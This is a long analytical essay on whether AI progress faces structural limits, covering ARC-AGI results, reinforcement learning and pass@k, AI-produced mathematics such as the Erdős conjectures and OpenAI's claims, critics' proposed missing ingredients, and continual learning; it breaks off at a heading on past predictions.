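Base models grew more than 10,000-fold in four years while ARC-AGI-1 scores barely moved, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the base models of March 2026 did poorly on the 2019 puzzles. This is evidence against the view that there was never a structural limit and the early models were just too small. By the test described at the start, Chollet's claim about scaling pretraining alone has held up well.

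The "never a limit" reading is more convincing for ARC-AGI-3. The same parameters scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, so the lower score reflects how people ran the model. Neither score came from a base model, though, because Astra had been trained extensively after pretraining. That training may be why it scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none.

A better explanation for the grid puzzles, and the one ARC Prize itself gives, is that the limit was real and developers removed it by adding reasoning and search to the earlier approach. A base model produces its answer in one go, so it has to recognise the rule almost at once. A reasoning model can guess a rule, check it against the example pairs, find where it fails and try another. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the ordinary version of Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000.

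People can also build the guessing and checking into the software around a model. When the company Poetiq did this with Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54% with no new pretraining, but the cost per task rose 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. After this change in method, much of the remaining limit was cost, which then fell quickly.

Results from some very small systems support the same explanation. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with 7 million parameters that improves its answer in up to 16 rounds. It reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1, more than the best system had managed in early 2024. Another network, with only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, is trained from scratch on each puzzle for about 20 minutes and solves 20% of them. Success on these puzzles therefore does not depend mainly on size, and large language models needed a way to adapt to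 each task.

Training on similar tasks probably also raised the ARC-AGI-2 scores, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. It cannot easily explain Poetiq's gain, which came from adding more checking to the same trained model, and practice games would not explain why Astra improved so much when it kept its reasoning. A cleaner test would use an entirely new format and score each model's first attempt before any developer had seen the format. ARC-AGI-3 came fairly close to this at launch, although developers had been able to try three of its games since July 2025. The leading models scored below 1% on it then. But models have caught up faster with each new ARC test. It took about five years for a model to do well on ARC-AGI-1, at most 16 months on ARC-AGI-2 and about seven months on ARC-AGI-3.

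Chollet and colleagues had already narrowed their claim in January 2026. They wrote that AI reasoning works reliably when the model's training covers the subject well and the answer can be checked, and that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in the same way. They described machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation to produce paradigm-shifting innovation" as firmly science fiction. Astra's results are some evidence against the first condition, since the games require almost no knowledge of any subject. The results do not test the second condition, because every game indicates when a level is complete.

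## Can a system trained on human work go beyond it?

The ARC games were new to the models, but the games' designers already knew the rules. A harder test is to ask for something nobody knows. A common argument holds that language models must fail this test because pretraining rewards them for matching human text. On this view, even a perfect model would only write as people do. It could combine what different people knew, but it couldn't produce knowledge that none of them had.

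The mathematics of pretraining gives the argument some support. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 40% of the chess players in the data choose the best move in some position, a perfect predictor gives that move a probability of 40%. If it picks its moves at random according to those probabilities, it also plays the best move 40% of the time.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

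To reach the lowest possible loss on human text, a model would need abilities that the people who wrote the text did not have. Someone who writes that the factors of 48,313,819 are 7,919 and 6,101 may have started with the factors and multiplied them, which takes a minute on paper. A model that processes the sentence from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest. A chemist can copy a result from an instrument, but a model would need to know enough chemistry to predict that result.

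This means the training task has no ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't show that training ever gets that far, because such demanding tokens barely affect the average loss. A perfect predictor would also still imitate. Given the first half of a weak student's essay, it would write a weak second half, even if it could write a better one. To get better work from it, developers need to choose its output differently or train it further.

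### Better chess than the players in the data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They proved that low-temperature sampling can produce this effect. Lowering the temperature, τ, makes the model favour its most probable moves more strongly. If the model gives move i a probability of pᵢ, it plays that move with probability

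$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Suppose the best move has a probability of 40% and six different mistakes have 10% each. At τ = 0.5 the model plays the best move 73% of the time, and at τ = 0.25 it does so 98% of the time. No single player has to be that reliable, because the players' mistakes differ and the best move wins something like a vote among them.

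The vote goes wrong if too many players make the same mistake. If the other 60% all choose the same bad move, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the best move's share from 40% to 31%. So the method works only if the players' errors vary enough that the best move is still the most popular.

The experiment refutes the claim that a model cannot outperform the people it learned from. It is weaker evidence against the claim that a model only recombines what those people knew, because many of the players in the example above did find the right move.

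### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning rewards success rather than resemblance to human work, so a solution no person has written can score as well as a familiar one. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in 2017 entirely by playing against itself, and it beat the strongest programs of the time. Language models instead start from pretraining, and during reinforcement learning they can learn only from successes they already happen to produce. Some researchers therefore think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use abilities it already had.

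The best-known evidence for this view comes from Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If there are M problems, and the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, then on average

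$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance of solving six of them and no chance of solving the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 50 | 99% | 60% |

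Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, and the base models did better when it was large. The base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output, could teach it new ways of reasoning.

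A high score at large k can partly reflect luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Guessing is less likely to explain high scores in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

Changes to training might help with problems like the four abandoned ones in the example. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model has no success to learn from. In a 2025 experiment called ProRL, Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. They reported that it solved some problems that the base model had failed in every attempt they gave it. Another option is to start with easier problems, so that some attempts succeed, and then move to harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that this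 kind of training can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

The argument that a base model could already have produced what a trained model produces also gets weaker as tasks get longer. A base model assigns some probability to almost any text, so whether it "could already" produce a proof depends on how many attempts it gets. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would need about 10^30 attempts to write the whole proof once, which is far too many to be practical. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds on 37% of attempts.

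Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, show how much the models themselves have changed. Epoch's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* combined 127 runs of GPT-5 and other models of its time, which together had solved 165 of 290 problems (57%) at least once. Epoch thought that further attempts by these models would probably not get past 70%. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

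Some of the earlier ceiling may have come from faulty problems, since Epoch's corrections addressed errors in 42% of the set. Astra also had better pretraining than earlier models, so its score can't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning. The people who wrote the FrontierMath problems already knew the answers, so solving them doesn't show that a system can go beyond human work.

### Sixty-eight open problems

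Open problems avoid that difficulty because they have no finished solution for a model to have memorised. But companies usually choose which results to announce. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that they report successes and not failures, and that outsiders seldom know how much computing or human help went into a result.

Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician, left hundreds of problems that people have used as an informal test of AI. Their difficulty varies enormously. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. GPT-5 had only found solutions already in the literature.

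*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tries to test whether AI models can go beyond human work, using 68 Erdős conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of Erdős problems, picked the ones he considered hardest and most interesting. He included a conjecture only if a person's solution to it would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof.

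In the official run, a model could try each conjecture only once, spending at most $300 and working for at most 72 hours. It had no internet access or human help, but it could run programs and search 476,000 mathematics papers written up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra solved one of the five problems on all six attempts, and another on only one of three. It made between two and five full attempts at each of 56 of the 63 conjectures it never solved.

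One of the three extra solutions was to a problem Erdős posed in 1931. He asked how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if every selection from them must have a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best previously known construction got it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, with enough numbers, the fraction can be as small as one likes.

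Erdős had also expected the opposite answer to another of the five problems, so a model that only repeated expert opinion would have been wrong on both. For each of the two problems that Astra solved most often, its successful attempts appear to include three distinct arguments, which also counts against the idea that it was reproducing a stored proof.

Two solutions out of 68 is still a low rate, at an expected cost of about $10,000 each. The rate might have been higher if everything had not had to be written in Lean. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines of code. Most of that code formalized a known result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

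The rate also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October, many of them through a single release from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the published results cover about one problem in eleven. The model may have solved others, since OpenAI published only what it considered significant. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company did not release its prompts and that the panel of mathematicians it consulted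 has not endorsed the results.

A day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The mistake ruined an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some of them to repair proofs, Retraction Watch reports.

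About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. The number of discoveries is therefore still uncertain, but zero is implausible because so many results have passed the Lean check.

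A proof can pass that check and still be unreadable. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

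OpenAI's most famous claim came a month earlier. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that it can. The example is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches while a smooth outside force acts on it. The official wording of the problem allows such a force, but the proof does not settle what happens without one.

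About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked simultaneously on the successful attempt. They wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version.

People steered the work, although OpenAI does not describe them as contributing mathematics. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. When about 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems and gave them that solution. Staff later used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the other groups.

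Scientific American reports that the central approach came from two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He alleged that OpenAI heard about their progress and adopted the method they were using. OpenAI admits that rumours prompted its effort but denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped train its models.

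Mathematicians are still checking the result. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, different from the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. So the result is probably right, but the written proof may not be the one Lean verified.

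If the result holds up, the most sceptical reading is that the agents extended a human method through an enormous amount of trial and error. That would still be recombination in the sense of the original argument, but mathematicians also build on one another's methods. Many of them had worked on this question, which had been open for about 90 years, so if recombination can produce such a result, being limited to recombination restricts AI very little.

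OpenAI's later claims are less settled. On 26 October the company announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how quickly any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c’è anche Kakeya* reports that two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are among the experts examining the disproof.

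It also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Such a proof would solve half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month before releasing it. In the blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critic denies that the manuscript solves half the problem and says it contains few new ideas.

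### Asking the question

Nearly all of this evidence concerns problems that people had already posed. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark does not test whether a model can find a problem worth solving, which is the harder part in much of mathematics. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to work out what his key intermediate results should be than to prove them.

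Models must be able to do some of this within a proof. Agents that work for 88 hours on one theorem have to decide which smaller statements to try to prove. Models may also choose larger questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in the October release were too specific, or too contrary to expert belief, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. They suspect that the model generated those questions itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

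The evidence is weaker where no program can check the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. Still, METR found something similar when it asked models to design evaluations.

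Outside mathematics, it can also be hard to tell who had the idea. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The model may have contributed something important, but the case is poor evidence that it can choose a promising subject and make a discovery alone.

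It is even harder to test whether a system can form a new concept. Astra solved the 1931 problem using a series of matrices, which are tables of numbers. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, regular grids of points in space, and found this a more natural way to see why it worked. However, Bloom had the advantage of starting from a finished proof, and nobody had asked Astra for such an explanation.

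Mathematicians usually judge a concept by what others can do with it. That takes years, and the most impressive AI proofs are only months old. A faster test would be to train a model only on text from before a known conceptual advance and see whether it arrives at the concept. But there is far less old text than new, so the model might fail only because it had too little data.

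## Is a necessary part of intelligence missing from the present approach?

Several well-known researchers think the present recipe leaves out something that human and animal minds have. They disagree about what it is.

| Who | What they think is missing | What they would add |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | A model of how the world will change | Networks that learn to predict abstract states, mainly from video |
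| Richard Sutton | Learning from the results of one's own actions | Agents that keep learning by reinforcement all their lives |
| Gary Marcus | Explicit symbols and rules | Hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs |
| Ilya Sutskever | The ability to generalise as well as people do | A better learning principle, which he has not published |
| Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy | Lasting learning on the job | A way to go on learning after release |

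Chollet's claim about fluid intelligence is similar. Any of these claims could be wrong, either because a large network may develop the missing part by itself during training or because the work may not require it.

### Predicting what happens next

LeCun argues that a mind needs a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, especially after an action. An agent with a good world model can test plans before it acts. He doubts that a system can learn such a model from text. He also thinks systems shouldn't predict raw video pixel by pixel, because most of the detail is unpredictable and irrelevant. A program that had to predict every pixel of a street scene would use much of its capacity on details such as the movement of leaves.

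His remedy is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder f, turns a piece of video into a list of numbers that describes it. A second network, g, receives the description of the visible part, x, and predicts the description of a hidden part, y. Training reduces the distance between the two:

$$\text{error} = \lVert g(f(x)) - f(y) \rVert$$

Because the error measures the difference between descriptions, not pixels, the encoder can omit the leaves. But it could also bring the error to zero by giving every video the same useless description. One way developers guard against this is to compute f(y) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder that training does not adjust directly.

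Meta trained its V-JEPA 2 model in this way on over a million hours of internet video. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it scored 77.3% on a test of recognising movements such as pushing or lifting. It scored 39.7% on predicting the next action in cooking videos, with five guesses allowed. Meta then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that this version could plan how to grasp and move objects in places it had never seen. The robot needed no practice or reward for the task, but people had to supply the intermediate goals.

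That is very little robot data for a useful skill. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, hopes to extend the idea to abstract goals such as entering a new market, but Transformer reports that these models can so far plan only fairly short, specific tasks.

Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, goes further than LeCun. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

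Researchers can check this by looking inside a network with a probe, a small program that learns to read a particular fact from the network's internal numbers. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Their probe could read the position of the pieces from the network, although nobody had shown the network a board or told it the rules. When they altered the internal numbers to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position, so it was using its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

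But what a network learns can be patchy. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York. Nearly all the routes the transformers generated were valid, yet the map implied by their output contained streets that do not exist, and forced detours made many routes fail. Sutton's claim that predicting a record of events cannot produce a model of them looks wrong, but LeCun could be right that models learned this way are unreliable. Experiments with small networks can't show how good the world model of a 2026 system is.

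No alternative appears to have beaten the leading language models on a broad test that both have taken. V-JEPA 2's main results are on video and robots, so it is hard to compare with a system that mostly writes text and code. Developers can also combine the two by attaching V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model that answers questions about video. ARC-AGI-3 is a more neutral test, because its games use no language and reward a player for working out what each action does. The near-perfect scores on it in autumn 2026 came from language models.

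Specialised systems do outperform general-purpose language models on narrower tasks. AlphaZero plays better chess than any of them, and a Waymo taxi can drive. Very small networks have also done well for their size on ARC-AGI-1, although language models score far higher.

### Learning from consequences

Sutton's main objection is that pretraining gives a model no goal. The data contain what somebody wrote, but nothing that marks it as a good or bad thing to write. In his alternative, an agent acts, sees what happens and learns from the outcome for as long as it runs. It has a policy that chooses actions, a perception system, a model of what each action leads to, and a value function that estimates how well things are going. The value function improves through temporal-difference learning:

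$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

V(s) is the estimated value of the present state, s′ is the next state, r is any reward received on the way, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then captures a piece and estimates it at 70%. With α = 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52%. The program can also use the 20-point jump as a signal that the capture was a good move, long before the game ends.

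Patel objects that reinforcement learning already gives language models goals, such as solving mathematics olympiad problems. Sutton accepts this for mathematics, where a system only has to work out the consequences of known assumptions. But he says that in the physical world a system has to learn the consequences, and that a language model will not change when something unexpected happens.

The ARC-AGI-3 results count against that last point, at least over short periods. When its reasoning was kept between turns, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median person, which it could only have done by changing its behaviour in response to what happened in the game. But its parameters (weights) stayed the same throughout, so a new copy of the model would have to learn the game from the beginning.

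Sutskever identifies a different gap, telling Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compares models to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student does well after 100 hours and will probably have the better career. Models win programming contests, but may fix one bug by introducing another and then bring back the first when the user complains. He suspects that developers choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks, so scores overstate how useful the models are.

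People learn to drive with much less practice than AI systems. A writer for Transformer passed her driving test after 50 supervised hours, or about 1,500 miles if she averaged 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven over 200 million miles, more than 130,000 times as far, plus billions of miles in simulation. Sutskever thinks evolution gave people excellent vision and control of movement, which may explain much of this gap. But evolution can't have prepared people for algebra or programming, which they also learn from relatively few examples. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. He also allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case part of the gap would be a resource limit.

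He says circumstances make it hard to discuss his principle in detail, so outsiders cannot test it. He does recommend value functions, but he says they only make reinforcement learning faster, so a developer could achieve the same results more slowly without them.

Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks the field has now returned to research "with big computers". He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He argues that proving a good idea takes little computing. AlexNet, the 2012 network that changed image recognition, used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel points out that people adopted the transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agrees. Finding its successor may require testing many candidates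 at scale, in which case progress would again depend on the supply of chips.

### Symbols and rules

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need help with abstract rules. In one of his early examples, a network learned to copy binary numbers, but all the training numbers were even, so the last digit was always 0. Given an odd number, the network still put 0 at the end, because training had never adjusted the weights for that digit towards any other answer. A programmer would write the rule "output x", which works for every x because x is a variable.

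Present models can write and run that program, and they write mathematical proofs that Lean checks step by step. Marcus regards such systems as the hybrids he called for. Their success partly supports him, because much of their reliability comes from symbolic software outside the network. But the network generates the programs and proofs, and it could not produce working ones without handling variables and rules to some extent. Most developers now agree with Marcus if he is claiming only that networks should have symbolic tools, but the evidence that they need symbolic machinery built into their design has weakened.

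### Why models stop learning when they are released

Patel (2025) had a more practical complaint. He spent over 100 hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, and it never got better, whereas his human editors kept noticing small things and improving. He compares training them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions, which could never be good enough.

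Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 to expect the decade of agents, not the year of agents. He said an agent should be almost like an employee or intern (Willison, 2025). Present models fall short of that partly because they can't remember what someone told them last week.

One reason developers freeze a model's weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network already knew. A model with only two weights is enough to show it:

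$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

A simple model might multiply each of two inputs by a weight and add the results. Both weights start at 1, so for the input (1, 1) the model correctly answers 2. It is then trained on one new example, the input (1, 0) with the answer 3. The second input is zero, so training changes only the first weight, which rises to 3. The model now wrongly answers 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would get both examples right, but training produces them only if it keeps including the old example. Developers can do the same with a large model by mixing old data with new, which takes time and computing power.

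Cost is another reason. If every customer had a personal copy of Llama 3.1 405B, each copy would take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the provider could no longer serve hundreds of people each time its chips read the weights. A cheaper method is to store only each customer's changes to the weights, in a compressed form called an adapter. A table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights has 100 million numbers, but an adapter can represent a change to it as the product of two narrow tables, each 10,000 by 16. Together they have 320,000 numbers, or 0.3% of the original.

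Safety is a harder problem. A model that keeps learning after release is no longer the one its developer tested, and users could teach it bad habits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that leaving out continual learning might be one way to keep AI safe.

### Long contexts, notes and retraining

A model can learn within a session because all the preceding text affects what it writes. Patel found that after he had rewritten several bad paragraphs of an essay, the model began to make good suggestions for the next one. The model lost this understanding of his taste when the session ended.

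The simplest substitute is to keep the session going. If a job produces 30,000 tokens a day, a context of 1 million tokens would last about a month, and one of 15 million would last 500 days. But standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so ten times as much text takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Long requests also use up capacity quickly, according to Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's chips.

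Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* calls this limit structural and cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that the computation must grow with the square of the length. The proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which would be false if OpenAI's claimed disproof of the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis holds up, because the strong version implies the ordinary one. Even if the proof stands, long contexts are still possible, though they require more computation.

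Written notes use fewer resources, but they leave things out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, condenses a long session into a summary. Patel saw Claude Code undo improvements that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary did not include the reason for them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with only its own notes and 98.6% with its reasoning kept as well, which gives a measure of this loss. Claude Opus 5's reported success with saved boards suggests that fuller notes may be enough. But these games are much shorter than six months in a job, and there are few public measurements on that scale.

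The remaining substitute is to retrain the model often. One of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid progress, replied to Patel that developers could give a model more training on data from real jobs every week, and eventually every day. He gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. Patel had given even odds that an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as quickly as a person by 2032.

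Another reply comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime. The largest known training run used nearly 1,700 times as much. So if models could learn as much as people do from the same amount of computation, developers would already have far more computing power than they needed. Greenblatt expects developers to automate AI research before models become that efficient.

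Anthropic's staff have been the most optimistic in public. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the next breakthrough to come from "infinite, perfect memory", according to The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* (2025). Patel thought that companies would release a broken early version long before one that works. If he is right, people will argue for years about whether the problem is solved.

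### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing, mainly search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods with human knowledge built in. Supporters of scaling often use this argument against their critics. They say that Marcus's symbols and LeCun's separate modules look like the hand-designed parts that lost in the past, and that the Othello network developed its own internal representation of the board without anyone designing one.

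Sutton thinks his lesson may count against language models. They use enormous amounts of computing, but they also absorb human knowledge from text, and the supply of text is limited. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero overtook its earlier program AlphaGo. AlphaGo started by learning from human games, while AlphaZero used none.

Patel asked why a language model could not be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that starting with human knowledge need not do harm, but that in practice researchers become attached to it and lose to those who don't. Both sides expect most future computing to go into learning from experience, so their main disagreement is over whether that learning should start from a language model.

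AlphaGo is weak evidence for avoiding pretraining now. It reached champion level with the help of human games before any program did so without them. AlphaZero could later learn without human games because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and play millions of games at no risk. No one can simulate an accountant's office perfectly, but a pretrained model will get at least some of the accountant's tasks right at first, which gives reinforcement learning successes to build on. Sutton also calls the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

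Even if a part is missing, it might never matter. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, and notes that language models might reach AGI, however one defines it, before any alternative is ready. In that case, the models could help find the missing part.

### When does a recipe become a different recipe?

Since 2024, developers have added reasoning training, software tools and stored notes to the language models of the scaling era. A critic can say that the old paradigm failed and something else replaced it, while a supporter can say that it grew. Sutskever acknowledges that when a developer finds a whole new way to train models, it becomes "a little bit ambiguous" whether that is still scaling.

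At a student hackathon at Stanford in February 2026, Altman bet that "there is another new architecture to find", one that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, the networks that came before them. Marcus quotes the remark in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and presents it as a retreat from Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

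But Altman was answering a question about undervalued areas of research, and added that models were now clever enough to help with the search. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he also told second-year students they would graduate into a world with AGI. Those students would graduate around 2028. The newspaper describes AGI as AI that learns and applies knowledge at least as well as people. Altman predicted a better architecture but did not say that AGI depends on it.

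To make a claim that can fail, its author has to fix the terms before the result is known. The claim should name an ability and a test with fresh tasks, list what the system may contain, cap the cost and give a date. Patel's complaint would be a good candidate. A client could hire several human video editors and set up several AI editors, chosen so that all of them start at about the same level. The client would rate their work on new assignments at the beginning and after six months, without knowing who did what. The measure would be

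$$\text{learning ratio} = \frac{\text{AI editor's improvement}}{\text{human editors' improvement}}$$

If the people improve from 5 to 8 out of 10 and an AI improves from 5 to 5.6, its ratio is 0.2. A critic could then predict that by the end of 2028 no AI editor with frozen weights will reach 0.5 for less than a human salary. Adding AI editors of other kinds would help to locate the fault:

| Which AI editors reach 0.5 | What follows |
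|---|---|
| One with frozen weights, notes and a long context | The critic is wrong, and this job does not require changing the weights |
| Only one that its developer retrains every week | Frozen weights were the obstacle, and ordinary training removes it |
| Only one with a new architecture or learning rule | The recipe lacked something this job needs |
| None | The ability is still missing, but the cause is unknown |

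Supporters of the present approach also have to say what they would count as a different approach. If the present one means large neural networks pretrained on human data and then trained further by reinforcement learning, it can include tools, notes and weekly retraining, but it excludes Sutton's agent, which starts with no human data. A language model that plans with a JEPA trained on video might or might not count, so the two sides would need to agree on its status before anyone builds one that works.

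## How have dated predictions of a halt turned out?

People have predicted the limits of AI since the 1950s, but seldom precisely enough to settle who was right. A prediction counts here if someone made it publicly and gave either a date or a task that others could check. This excludes many famous claims, such as LeCun's remark in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun* (2022) that the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. He named no test that a cat would pass and a computer would fail.

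In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They were off by 30 years, as IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such optimism in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, noting that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to a program from MIT. People still say this loss disproved his prediction, but Dreyfus replied that he had only described the programs of 1965.

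Dreyfus had a structural argument. He thought good chess players see at once which part of the board matters, and he doubted that programs could do the same. He may have been right about what Deep Blue lacked, but it won without that ability by examining about 200 million positions a second.

### Tasks that models were never going to manage

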